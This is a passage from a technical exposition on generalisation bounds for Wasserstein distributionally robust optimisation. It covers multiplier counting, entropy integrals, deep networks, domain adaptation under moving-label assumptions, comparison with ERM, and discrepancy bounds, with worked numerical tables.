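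The optimal multiplier does diverge. For the loss $Lz$ on a long interval and $p=2$, it is $L/(2\rho)$. But away from the ends of the interval $\phi_\lambda(z)=Lz+L^2/(4\lambda)$, which hardly changes with $\lambda$ once $\lambda$ is large. The proof of Theorem 2 counts multipliers as if the adversary always moved points across the whole data space. With an $L$-Lipschitz loss and $p>1$, it never pays to move a point farther than $(L/\lambda)^{1/(p-1)}$, because beyond that distance the penalty exceeds any possible gain. If we put this distance into the count, all $\lambda\ge0$ together act like one extra parameter with a range of

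$$\int_0^\infty\min\big\{\mathrm{diam},\,(L/\lambda)^{1/(p-1)}\big\}^p\,d\lambda=p\,L\,\mathrm{diam}.$$

The middle term becomes $48\,p\,L\,\mathrm{diam}/\sqrt n$, which does not depend on $\rho$. So the blow-up comes from how the proof counts multipliers, and the reviewer's intuition about the learning problem was right.

At very small radii an even simpler argument works better. The robust risk of an $L$-Lipschitz loss lies between the ordinary risk and the ordinary risk plus $L\rho$, whether the ball is centred at $P$ or at $P_n$. The excess robust risk is therefore at most the usual sampling terms for ERM plus $2L\rho$. The next table uses the earlier ten-parameter class with $C(F)=4.74$ and $L=M=\mathrm{diam}=1$, now with $p=2$ and a million examples.

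| radius ρ | Theorem 2 | with the new count | ERM terms plus 2ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 48 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.12 |

In *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, Tu, Zhang and Tao repair the case $p=1$ by replacing the interval $[0,L]$ with one whose length $\Lambda$ depends on $\rho$. For each function and each sample, they bound the best multiplier above and below, and these two bounds meet as $\rho$ goes to zero. The new interval covers the bounds for all functions and samples. The middle term of their generalisation bound is proportional to $\Lambda$, and they note that this term vanishes at $\rho=0$.

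That is true at exactly zero, since ERM involves no multiplier, but $\Lambda$ need not shrink as $\rho$ approaches zero. If $F$ contains a constant function, whose multiplier is 0, and a function that rises from some data point with slope $L$, whose multiplier is near $L$ at small radii, the interval still has length $L$. The gain is at large radii, where $\Lambda\le M/\rho$. For example, with $L=10$, $M=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the length falls from 10 to at most 2. Tu and colleagues also assume less than a common Lipschitz constant. The loss may rise from each data point at any finite rate, which can depend on the point and on the function. Even the fragile function $f_1$ satisfies this condition, although $\Lambda$ is then as large as $M/\rho$.

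Another approach starts from ERM and adds corrections for the radius. Suppose $p=2$, the data space is all of $\mathbb{R}^d$, and the gradient of each loss changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. Gao shows that the robust risk then equals $R(P,f)+\rho\,G(P,f)$ up to an error of $\beta\rho^2$, where $G(P,f)$ is the root mean square of the gradient's length under $P$. The same holds around $P_n$, so

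$$|R_\rho(P_n,f)-R_\rho(P,f)|\le|R(P_n,f)-R(P,f)|+\rho\,|G(P_n,f)-G(P,f)|+2\beta\rho^2.$$

An and Gao (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization*, prove bounds of this form for general $p$ and for losses with kinks. At $\rho=0$ only the ERM error remains. The gradient term also shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ if the gradient functions form a small enough class and no loss in $F$ has zero gradient on almost all source data. But the term $2\beta\rho^2$ does not depend on $n$. With $\beta=1$ it is 0.0002 at $\rho=0.01$ and 0.18 at $\rho=0.3$. It is negligible for the tiny adversarial perturbations An and Gao had in mind. For a large fixed shift, Theorem 2 is better because its bound still goes to zero as $n$ grows.

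Theorem 2 also assumes that the radius is fixed before the data are seen, which rules out choosing it by cross-validation. This assumption is easy to relax for $p=1$, because the interval $[0,L]$ is the same at every radius and uniform convergence over all pairs $(\lambda,f)$ therefore covers all radii at once. If the radius depends on the data, so does the best function $f_\rho$, and bounding its error uniformly about doubles the constants.

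### The entropy integral for two small classes

Lee and Raginsky work out their bound for a single neuron with squared loss, $f(x,y)=(y-s(w\cdot x))^2$. Here $s$ is a smooth bounded function, the weight vector $w$ has length at most 1, the inputs lie in a ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions, and $|y|\le B$. Replacing $w$ by $w'$ changes the loss by at most $D\|w-w'\|$ at every point, where

$$D=2r\,(B+\sup|s|)\,\sup|s'|.$$

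It takes at most $(3/v)^d$ points to approximate the unit ball of weights within $v$. So $N(F,u)\le(3D/u)^d$ for $u<D$, and a single function is enough for larger $u$. This gives

$$C(F)\le\int_0^D\sqrt{d\log(3D/u)}\,du\le\tfrac32D\sqrt d.$$

With $s=\tanh$ and $r=B=1$, we get $D=4$ and $C(F)\le6\sqrt d$. The largest loss is 4, so the bound is informative once it falls below 4. Lee and Raginsky's formula gives a Lipschitz constant of 11.3, and the diameter is 2.83.

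| inputs d | 48 C(F) | 48 L diam | term with M, δ = 0.05 | examples needed for a bound below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 911 | 1,536 | 16 | 379,000 |
| 784 | 8,064 | 1,536 | 16 | 5.8 million |

The formula for squared loss given earlier yields a Lipschitz constant of 5.7, which would halve the 1,536.

Their other class contains all predictors with norm at most $r$ in the function space of a Gaussian kernel. This class has infinitely many dimensions, yet its entropy integral is finite and the bound still shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. The constant is the problem. It contains the factor

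$$\Big(32+\frac{2560\,d\,r_0^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{(d+1)/2},$$

where $r_0$ is the radius of the input ball and $\sigma$ the kernel width. With $r=B=r_0=\sigma=1$ and only two inputs, the bound is about $1.5\times10^8/\sqrt n$, and it takes more than $10^{15}$ examples to bring it below the largest possible loss of 4. With ten inputs the numerator exceeds $10^{29}$.

### Deep networks

The Lipschitz constant of modern networks is hard to control. Transformers, for example, rely on self-attention, and *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. It does have one on a ball of fixed radius, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains, and Theorem 2 already assumes bounded data.

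A finite Lipschitz constant can still be enormous. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text while enforcing an upper bound on the constant. With a bound below 10, the model reached 21% accuracy, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of $10^{264}$. Smaller networks did better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a fully connected network with a bound of 15.2 was as accurate (45%) as one with a bound of 7,619.

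These figures overstate how sensitive the networks are. Exact constants are hard to compute, so Newhouse and colleagues combine bounds for the separate components, which assumes that every component reaches its worst case at the same time. In the model with the bound of $10^{264}$, the largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The bounds apply to the network's output, so a bound for the loss must also account for the slope of the loss function.

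For Theorem 2 with $p=1$, the multiplier never exceeds $M/\rho$, so a huge Lipschitz constant matters less than its size suggests. With $M=\mathrm{diam}=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, we can replace $10^{264}$ by 10. The middle term is then $480/\sqrt n$, which falls below 1 at about 230,000 examples.

The entropy integral is a harder obstacle. Consider ReLU networks of width $w$ and depth $\ell$ whose weights are at most $b\ge1$ in size. According to *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), the logarithm of the covering number at precision $u<1/2$ is at most a constant times

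$$w^2\ell\,\log\frac{(w+1)^\ell\,b^\ell}{u},$$

and for widths and depths of at least 60 it is also at least a smaller constant times this. The entropy integral therefore grows like $w\,\ell\sqrt{\log((w+1)b)}$. This is faster than the square root of the number of weights, which is roughly $w\sqrt\ell$. Take $w=100$, $\ell=60$ and $b=1$, which means about 600,000 weights. If the unspecified constant is 1 and the losses form a class of the same size as the networks, $C(F)$ is about 6,400. For a loss between 0 and 1, Theorem 2 then says nothing below about 96 billion examples.

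Measuring a network by the norms of its weight matrices does not solve the problem. Tu and colleagues derive a norm-based bound for classification. For three layers of width 100, inputs of length at most 1, a margin of 1, and weight matrices with spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 5, its complexity term is about $1.3\times10^6/\sqrt n$, which exceeds 1 until $n$ reaches 1.7 trillion. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) instead studies deep classes through their function spaces. For ReLU networks, each of these classes contains the shallower ones, so known lower bounds on the entropy of shallow classes hold at every depth.

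Theorem 2 is therefore uninformative for networks of practical size, but most of the trouble is not specific to DRO, since an ERM bound based on the same entropy integral would be uninformative too. The term that Theorem 2 adds for the search over multipliers depends on width and depth only through $L$. Chu reaches a similar conclusion for adversarial training. Earlier bounds on the extra complexity of adversarial training grew with the width and depth of the network. Chu's bound contains neither, and in experiments on real data the measured gap did not grow sharply with either. In exchange, the rate is again slow, of order $n^{-1/d}$.

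## Deriving a domain-adaptation bound from the theorem

In domain adaptation, the learner has labelled examples from the source but often only unlabelled inputs from the target. A hospital, for example, may have thousands of diagnosed scans from an old scanner and only undiagnosed ones from its replacement. Lee and Raginsky apply their theorem on excess robust risk to this setting. Their Theorem 4 bounds the trained model's excess risk on the target, which is its risk minus that of the best function for $Q$. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper pointed out that the theory is about minimising worst-case risk, whereas domain adaptation is about ordinary risk on one distribution. The proof therefore has to relate the two risks.

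### From the worst case back to one target

Suppose that $W_1(P,Q)\le\rho$, so the target lies in the ball around the source. Let $f_Q^*$ again be the function in $F$ with the lowest risk on $Q$. The robust risk is a maximum over the ball, so

$$R(Q,\hat f)\le R_\rho(P,\hat f).$$

For $f_Q^*$ we need an inequality in the other direction. By the triangle inequality, any two distributions in the ball are at most $2\rho$ apart, and the risks of an $L$-Lipschitz loss on them differ by at most $2L\rho$. Hence $R_\rho(P,f_Q^*)\le R(Q,f_Q^*)+2L\rho$, and together the two inequalities give

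$$R(Q,\hat f)-R(Q,f_Q^*)\le\Big(R_\rho(P,\hat f)-\inf_{f\in F}R_\rho(P,f)\Big)+2L\rho.$$

The bracket is the excess robust risk, which Theorem 2 bounds by a term of order $n^{-1/2}$. Converting this into a bound on the actual target risk adds $2L\rho$, which more source data do not reduce at a fixed radius.

To use this inequality, the learner needs a radius of at least $W_1(P,Q)$. That distance compares joint distributions of inputs and labels, and the learner has no target labels.

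### A radius from unlabelled inputs

Lee and Raginsky get around the missing labels with an assumption from Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*. Let $P_X$ and $Q_X$ be the distributions of the inputs alone. An unknown map $T$ turns source inputs into target inputs, and each input keeps its label distribution on the way:

$$Q(y\mid T(x))=P(y\mid x).$$

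This describes a drifting sensor or a change in lighting. A photograph of a cat taken at dusk has different pixel values from one taken at noon, but it still shows a cat. Under covariate shift, by contrast, the label distribution at each $x$ stays the same when the input distribution changes.

If $T$ is invertible and also moves $P_X$ to $Q_X$ at the lowest possible cost, then

$$W_1(P,Q)=W_1(P_X,Q_X).$$

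Under the assumption, moving each example $(x,y)$ to $(T(x),y)$ turns $P$ into $Q$ without changing any label, so $W_1(P,Q)\le W_1(P_X,Q_X)$. Conversely, any coupling of $P$ and $Q$ contains a coupling of their inputs, and label changes can only add to the average distance moved, so $W_1(P,Q)\ge W_1(P_X,Q_X)$. This second inequality doesn't need the assumption. When the assumption fails, unlabelled data can therefore make the shift look too small but never too large.

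The distance between the input distributions is also unknown, but the learner has $n$ source inputs and $m$ target inputs. Let $\widehat W$ be the Wasserstein distance between these two samples, which a linear program can compute. By the triangle inequality, $W_1(P_X,Q_X)$ is at most $\widehat W$ plus the distance of each sample from its own distribution. Lee and Raginsky bound these two sampling errors with the Fournier–Guillin rate and train at the radius

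$$\hat\rho=\widehat W+\Big(\frac{\log(4C_a/\delta)}{C_b\,n}\Big)^{1/d}+\Big(\frac{\log(4C_a/\delta)}{C_b\,m}\Big)^{1/d}.$$

Here $d>2$ is the dimension of the inputs, and $C_a$ and $C_b$ are constants that depend on $d$ and on the diameter of the input space. Theorem 4 for $p=1$ then states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(Q,\hat f)-R(Q,f_Q^*)\le 2L\hat\rho+\frac{48\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{48\,L\,\mathrm{diam}}{\sqrt n}+3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

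Courty and colleagues give a running time of order $(n+m)\,nm\log(n+m)$ for solving the linear program exactly, which is about $3\times10^{19}$ steps for a million inputs on each side. An approximate solution is still safe, because any valid coupling of the two samples has an objective value of at least $\widehat W$, so the approximation can make the radius too large but not too small.

Lee and Raginsky state the theorem for general $p$, but their sampling margins are too small for $p>1$. In *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013), Fournier and Guillin bound the probability that the transport cost $W_p^p$ exceeds $x$, with $x^{d/p}$ in the exponent. Setting $x=r^p$ gives $r^d$ in the exponent for the distance $W_p$. Lee and Raginsky use $r^{d/p}$ for the distance, so their margins shrink like $n^{-p/d}$ when they should shrink like $n^{-1/d}$.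 With $p=2$, ten dimensions and a million examples, their margin is 0.063 when it should be 0.25, ignoring constants. The two exponents agree at $p=1$, so the rest of this section uses $W_1$.

### The radius depends on the training data

Theorem 2 requires $\rho$ to be fixed before the data are drawn, but $\hat\rho$ depends on the source inputs that are also used for training. Lee and Raginsky's proof applies Theorem 2 at a fixed $\rho$ and then replaces $\rho$ with $\hat\rho$. This replacement needs more justification, because a guarantee that fails with probability 5% at each fixed radius could fail more often at a radius computed from the same sample.

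One remedy is to split the source data and use one part to set the radius and the other to train. For $p=1$ there is a better one, which needs no splitting and leads to the same bound. It uses uniform convergence for the dual functions $\phi_{\lambda,f}$ from the proof of Theorem 2. Let

$$\Delta_n=\sup_{f\in F,\ 0\le\lambda\le L}\big(\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_{\lambda,f}]-\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\phi_{\lambda,f}]\big).$$

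Since the interval $[0,L]$ serves every radius, $R_\rho(P,f)\le R_\rho(P_n,f)+\Delta_n$ holds for all $f$ and all $\rho>0$ at once, including $\hat\rho$. Write $L_*$ for the Lipschitz constant of $f_Q^*$ and $\varepsilon_n$ for the sampling error of that one fixed function. If $W_1(P,Q)\le\hat\rho$, then

$$\begin{aligned}
R(Q,\hat f)&\le R_{\hat\rho}(P,\hat f)\\
&\le R_{\hat\rho}(P_n,\hat f)+\Delta_n\\
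&\le R_{\hat\rho}(P_n,f_Q^*)+\Delta_n\\
&\le R(P_n,f_Q^*)+L_*\hat\rho+\Delta_n\\
&\le R(P,f_Q^*)+L_*\hat\rho+\Delta_n+\varepsilon_n\\
&\le R(Q,f_Q^*)+L_*\big(\hat\rho+W_1(P,Q)\big)+\Delta_n+\varepsilon_n.
\end{aligned}$$

The third line holds because $\hat f$ minimises the robust risk at the radius $\hat\rho$, whatever its value. The fourth and sixth lines use the Lipschitz condition, and the fifth uses Hoeffding's inequality.

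The bound can fail in four ways: $\Delta_n$ may be too large, $\varepsilon_n$ may be too large, or either of the two input samples may be too far from its distribution. Allowing each failure a probability of $\delta/4$ gives exactly the sampling terms of Theorem 4. No constant has to double, because the comparison function $f_Q^*$ depends on neither the sample nor the radius. The chain of inequalities also improves the bound slightly, since $L_*(\hat\rho+W_1(P,Q))$ is at most $2L\hat\rho$ and can be much smaller if the best function for the target is smooth.

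### When labels do not move with the inputs

The moving-label assumption matters more than this technical gap. Let source inputs be uniform on $[0,1]$, with label 1 above 0.5 and label 0 below, and let target inputs be uniform on $[0.3,1.3]$. Changing a label has a transport cost of 1, as in Lee and Raginsky's classification example.

If labels move with the inputs, the target's threshold is at 0.8. Moving every example by 0.3 turns the source into the target, and $W_1(P,Q)=0.3$. If the labelling rule stays fixed, the threshold remains at 0.5 and the share of examples with label 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8. At least 0.3 of the mass must then change label, and the inputs must still move by 0.3 on average, so $W_1(P,Q)=0.6$.

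| | labels move with inputs | labelling rule stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| target threshold | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| distance between input distributions | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $W_1(P,Q)$ | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| error rate on $Q$ of the rule "label 1 above 0.5" | 30% | 0% |

The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, and $\widehat W$ tends to 0.3 in both. With a fixed rule, a ball of radius 0.3 is too small to contain the target, so the first step of the proof of Theorem 4 fails. But the fixed rule is the easy case for a learner, because a classifier that is perfect on the source stays perfect on the target. The Wasserstein distance counts the change in label proportions as part of the shift, even though this change does not increase the classifier's error.

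Under the moving-label assumption, every example keeps its label, so label proportions are the same in source and target. A user who knows that a disease is more common among the new patients can therefore reject the assumption without any target labels.

Equal proportions do not confirm it, however. Keep the inputs uniform on $[0,1]$ in both domains, and let the target have label 1 below 0.5 instead of above. Half the labels are 1 in each domain, and the input distributions are identical. The estimate $\widehat W$ and the sampling margins all tend to zero as the samples grow. (In one dimension the margins shrink faster than the formula for $d>2$, which makes no difference here.)

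Now let $F$ contain the absolute losses of two predictors, $g_1(x)=x$ and $g_2(x)=1-x$. Both losses have Lipschitz constant 1.

| | risk on source | risk on target |
|---|---|---|
| $g_1(x)=x$ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| $g_2(x)=1-x$ | 0.75 | 0.25 |

At small radii, DRO picks $g_1$, whose excess risk on the target is 0.5. The right-hand side of Theorem 4 tends to zero, so the guarantee fails by as much as 0.5. The true distance $W_1(P,Q)$ is 0.5, but we cannot determine it from any amount of unlabelled data.

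The labels in this example follow a map, $T(x)=1-x$, which moves each input and its label to the mirror position. But $T$ is not the optimal map between the two input distributions, because they can be matched by leaving every point in place. The assumption thus requires both that the labels follow some map and that this map be optimal. A physical cause such as a sensor fault need not produce the optimal map. A successor to Lee and Raginsky's source for the assumption, by several of the same authors, is openly sceptical of it. In that paper, *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017) write that there is "no clear reason" why a transformation that aligns the inputs should preserve the label distributions.

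When the assumption holds, the learner can do better than Theorem 4 guarantees. If every input moves by 0.3 and keeps its label, the learner can estimate the move from the means of the two samples, add it to the source inputs and train on the result, which is nearly a labelled sample from the target. The excess risk then goes to zero, while the bound in Theorem 4 keeps a term of at least $2L\times0.3$. *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation* (2019) proves a similar result for linear transport maps, where the target risk converges to its lowest possible value without any target labels. According to the paper, the result avoids an impossibility theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues by making the strong assumption that the map is linear.

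DRO does have an advantage here, because it does not require knowing which map the labels followed. In the example with shifted inputs, a second map is also optimal under $W_1$. It leaves inputs between 0.3 and 1 in place and moves those below 0.3 up by 1. If the labels had followed that map, $W_1(P,Q)$ would still be 0.3 and the ball would still contain the target, but adding 0.3 to every input would give the wrong labels.

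### A corrected radius for smoothly varying labels

A fixed labelling rule need not defeat the method if labels change gradually with the inputs. Suppose that source and target share the same $p(y\mid x)$, and that the total variation distance between the label distributions at $x$ and $x'$ is at most $\gamma\|x-x'\|$. Take the cheapest coupling of the inputs. For each pair $(x,x')$, we can draw the two labels jointly so that they differ with probability at most $\gamma\|x-x'\|$. Adding the cost of the label changes gives

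$$W_1(P,Q)\le(1+\gamma)\,W_1(P_X,Q_X).$$

Multiplying $\hat\rho$ by $1+\gamma$ therefore restores the guarantee. If the relation between inputs and labels also changes, by an average total variation distance of $\eta$ over the target inputs, the radius must increase by a further $\eta$.

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) divides a shift in a similar way. For prediction sets that should contain the true label with a chosen probability, it bounds the loss of coverage by a Lipschitz constant times the covariate shift, plus a term for concept shift. Chen and Xia also use a Lipschitz condition on the label distribution in one of their proofs.

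The size of the correction depends on how sharply the labels change. If we replace the threshold in the example with shifted inputs by a ramp of width $w$ centred on 0.5, along which the probability of label 1 rises linearly from 0 to 1, then $\gamma=1/w$.

| width of the ramp | γ | true $W_1(P,Q)$ | corrected radius, $(1+\gamma)\times0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.555 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.598 | 0.9 |
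| 0.1 | 10 | 0.600 | 3.3 |
| 0 (threshold) | infinite | 0.600 | infinite |

The correction is nearly exact for the widest ramp. For a ramp of width 0.1, it gives a radius larger than the data space's diameter of 2.3, so the ball contains every distribution. This happens because $\gamma$ describes the steepest point of the ramp, which few inputs cross.

Courty, Habrard and colleagues relax the condition for that reason. They let $\phi(t)$ bound the share of matched source–target pairs whose labels differ by more than $t$ times the distance between the inputs. For labels that are either 0 or 1, a pair with different labels either belongs to this share or is at least $1/t$ apart, and by Markov's inequality the share of pairs that far apart is at most $t\,W_1(P_X,Q_X)$. Hence

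$$W_1(P,Q)\le(1+t)\,W_1(P_X,Q_X)+\phi(t).$$

For the hard threshold, if we match each $x$ with $x+0.3$, 30% of the pairs have different labels. As $t$ goes to zero, the bound tends to $0.3+0.3=0.6$, the true distance.

Neither $\gamma$ nor $\phi$ can be estimated from unlabelled data. Labelled source examples give some idea of $\gamma$ where the source has inputs, but in this example 30% of the target lies above 1, where the source has no inputs. For that part of the target, the correction is an assumption about unobserved labels. Source examples give no information about $\eta$, however many there are.

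*Distributionally Robust Domain Adaptation* (2022) faces the same obstacle with a ball around a reweighted source sample. Its first lemma gives a radius at which the ball contains the reweighted source distribution, but the ball may not contain the target, so a separate theorem has to enlarge the radius. This paper, too, identifies the missing target labels as a key difficulty.

### What the sampling margin adds

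Even if the moving-label assumption holds, the two sampling margins in $\hat\rho$ are large. With $n=m=10^6$, $\delta=0.05$, and the unknown constants $C_a$ and $C_b$ set to 1, each margin in ten dimensions is $(\log(80)/10^6)^{1/10}\approx0.29$. Together they add about 0.58 to the radius and $1.16L$ to the bound.

| input dimension d | each margin | added to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.07 L |
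| 5 | 0.085 | 0.34 L |
| 10 | 0.29 | 1.16 L |
| 20 | 0.54 | 2.16 L |

For the ten-parameter class from earlier, with $L=M=\mathrm{diam}=1$, the other sampling terms come to 0.28. The total exceeds 1.4 even without any shift, so the bound is vacuous, because no loss in the class exceeds 1. Reducing the margins' contribution to $0.1L$ in ten dimensions would take about $5\times10^{16}$ examples from each domain.

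Another NeurIPS reviewer of Lee and Raginsky objected in 2018 that the part on domain adaptation brings back the dependence on dimension that Theorem 2 avoids, "losing the merits of previous bounds".

Setting the constants to 1 is a guess, but published constants do not help. *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) shows that, for any distribution on a ten-dimensional ball of diameter 1, the expected distance between sample and source is at most $5.73\,n^{-1/10}$. At a million examples this is 1.44, more than the diameter. For the uniform distribution, Fournier also gives an asymptotic lower bound of about $0.48\,n^{-1/10}$, or 0.12 at a million examples. The true value lies somewhere between the two bounds, and Fournier hopes that their ratio is pessimistic.

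There is a way to shrink the margins without better constants. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula, $\widehat W$ is a supremum of differences between sample means, and a supremum can adapt to the accidents of the samples. On average it is therefore too large:

$$\mathbb{E}[\widehat W]\ge W_1(P_X,Q_X).$$

This is the optimizer's curse again, but here it errs on the safe side. The radius needs a margin only for samples in which $\widehat W$ falls below its own average. Replacing one source input changes $\widehat W$ by at most $\mathrm{diam}/n$, and replacing one target input changes it by at most $\mathrm{diam}/m$. McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds the fluctuations of such functions, then gives

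$$W_1(P_X,Q_X)\le\widehat W+\mathrm{diam}\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2}\Big(\frac1n+\frac1m\Big)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. For diameter 1 and the sample sizes above, the margin is 0.002 instead of 0.58. It contains no unknown constant, so a user can compute it, and the rest of the proof of Theorem 4 for $p=1$ stays the same.

The bound still depends on the dimension, because $\widehat W$ itself is still too large. If there is no shift and the inputs are uniform on the ten-dimensional ball, two samples of a million points are on average at least about 0.12 apart. DRO then trains at a radius of 0.12 or more even though there is no shift to protect against, and the term $2L\hat\rho$ is at least $0.24L$.

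A better estimator could not remove this bias in general. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) shows that, for any estimator of a distribution, there is a distribution on the unit cube for which the expected $W_1$ error is at least of order $n^{-1/d}$. Liang (2019) proves in *On the Minimax Optimality of Estimating the Wasserstein Metric* that the best worst-case rate for estimating only the distance between two distributions matches the rate for estimating a distribution up to a factor of order $\log\log n/\log n$.

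If the source and target differ only along a few directions, for instance because new lighting changes little besides an image's brightness, an estimator that exploits this structure can avoid the slow rate caused by high dimension. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019) show this in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, but they conjecture that no computationally efficient estimator can do the same.

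### The same bound for ordinary training

Theorem 4 would be an argument for DRO if ERM had no comparable guarantee, but it has one under the same Lipschitz condition. Let $\tilde f$ minimise the average training loss, and let $e_n$ be the bound on its ordinary excess risk on the source. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
R(Q,\tilde f)&\le R(P,\tilde f)+L\,W_1(P,Q)\\
&\le R(P,f_Q^*)+e_n+L\,W_1(P,Q)\\
&\le R(Q,f_Q^*)+e_n+2L\,W_1(P,Q).
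\end{aligned}$$

Li and colleagues prove a slightly finer version. Their bound for ERM is $L\,W_1(P,Q)$, plus the lowest achievable risk on the source minus the lowest on the target, plus

$$e_n=\frac{24\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The difference between the two lowest risks is itself at most $L\,W_1(P,Q)$, which brings back the factor of 2.

Every term in this bound is at most as large as its counterpart in Theorem 4. In Theorem 4, the radius $\hat\rho$ has to be at least $W_1(P,Q)$, the coefficient of $C(F)$ is 48 instead of 24, and there is an extra term for the search over multipliers. For the ten-parameter class with a million examples and a shift of 0.1, ERM's bound is 0.32, while DRO's is 0.48 even if the learner knows $W_1(P,Q)$ exactly.

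ERM also doesn't need to know the distance to train, so its bound still holds for the flipped labels, where the bound on excess risk is 1 and the actual value is 0.5. Computing the bound's value still requires knowing $W_1(P,Q)$, which requires the moving-label assumption as before.

The factor of 2 is necessary for both ERM and DRO. Let the source put all its mass at 0 and the target all its mass at 0.1, inside the data space $[-0.5,0.5]$, and let $F$ contain $f_1(z)=1+z$ and $f_2(z)=1.02-z$. On the source, $f_1$ has risk 1 and $f_2$ has risk 1.02, so ERM picks $f_1$. DRO with the correct radius of 0.1 adds 0.1 to both risks, so it also picks $f_1$. On the target, the risks are 1.10 and 0.92. Both methods therefore have an excess risk of 0.18, close to the bound of $2L\,W_1(P,Q)=0.2$. When all losses are equally steep, the Wasserstein penalty is the same for every function and cannot change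 which one DRO picks.

Li and colleagues give a similar example with the losses $|1-\theta z|$ for $\theta$ between 0 and 1, where the source is a single point at $z=1$. ERM gives $\theta=1$, and so does DRO at every radius below 1. In this example, their bound for ERM holds with equality for every target.

DRO can have an advantage only when the functions in $F$ differ in steepness, which is the case Zeng and Lam had in mind. The shift term is then $(L+L_*)\,W_1(P,Q)$ for ERM and, by the direct chain with an exact radius, $2L_*W_1(P,Q)$ for DRO. This difference does not appear in Theorem 4, which uses the common constant $L$ for both functions. Suppose $L=10$, $L_*=1$ and $W_1(P,Q)=0.05$, with $C(F)=4.74$ and $M=\mathrm{diam}=1$ as before. With a hundred million examples and a known distance, the bound is 0.17 for DRO and 0.56 for ERM. With a million examples, ERM has the smaller bound,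 0.67 compared with 0.81 for DRO, because the search over multipliers adds more to the DRO bound than the smaller Lipschitz constant removes.

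## How discrepancy bounds for domain adaptation differ

Theorem 4 and the matching bound for ERM both measure the shift by how far the source distribution must move to match the target, labels included. An older family of bounds measures how differently the available predictors behave on source and target inputs, and uses a separate term for any conflict between source and target labels.

### A distance made of disagreements

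Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a class $\mathcal H$ of classifiers with outputs 0 and 1. Let $R(P,h)$ be the error rate of classifier $h$ on $P$, and let $P(h\neq h')$ be the probability that $h$ and $h'$ disagree on a source input. Disagreement involves no labels. The discrepancy is the largest change in disagreement between the two domains:

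$$\mathrm{disc}(P_X,Q_X)=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|P(h\neq h')-Q(h\neq h')\big|.$$

(Ben-David and colleagues define a divergence twice as large and then halve it in their theorem.) The labels enter through the best joint error,

$$J=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big\{R(P,h)+R(Q,h)\big\},$$

which is small only if a single classifier does well in both domains. Every $h\in\mathcal H$ then satisfies

$$R(Q,h)\le R(P,h)+\mathrm{disc}(P_X,Q_X)+J.$$

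For the proof, let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains $J$. If $h$ makes an error on a target example, either $h^*$ also makes an error there or the two disagree. Moving the disagreement from target to source costs at most the discrepancy. And if $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on a source example, one of them is wrong. Hence

$$\begin{aligned}
R(Q,h)&\le R(Q,h^*)+Q(h\neq h^*)\\
&\le R(Q,h^*)+P(h\neq h^*)+\mathrm{disc}(P_X,Q_X)\\
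&\le R(Q,h^*)+R(P,h)+R(P,h^*)+\mathrm{disc}(P_X,Q_X).
\end{aligned}$$

The two errors of $h^*$ add up to $J$.

The bound holds for every classifier in the class, whether ERM, DRO or a coin toss chose it. It also gives no reason to train against a worst case. Neither the discrepancy nor $J$ depends on $h$, so the classifier with the smallest right-hand side is the one with the lowest source error. For ERM, applying the inequality once in each direction gives an excess risk on the target of at most

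$$e_n+2\big(\mathrm{disc}(P_X,Q_X)+J\big),$$

where $e_n$ is again the bound on its excess risk on the source. In the Wasserstein version, $2L\,W_1(P,Q)$ stands in place of the last term.

### What unlabelled data can estimate

Labelled source data give the source error, and unlabelled inputs from both domains give the discrepancy. With $m$ inputs from each domain, Ben-David and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all $h\in\mathcal H$ satisfy

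$$R(Q,h)\le R(P,h)+\widehat{\mathrm{disc}}+4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}+J.$$

Here $\widehat{\mathrm{disc}}$ is the discrepancy between the two samples and $v$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal H$, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. The formula uses the true source error, so replacing it with the training error adds the usual sampling term.

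For linear classifiers with ten features, $v=11$. With a million data points per domain and $\delta=0.05$, the square-root term is 0.07, and halving it takes slightly more than four times the data. The discrepancy avoids the slow convergence rate of the Wasserstein distance because it compares the samples only through pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal H$.

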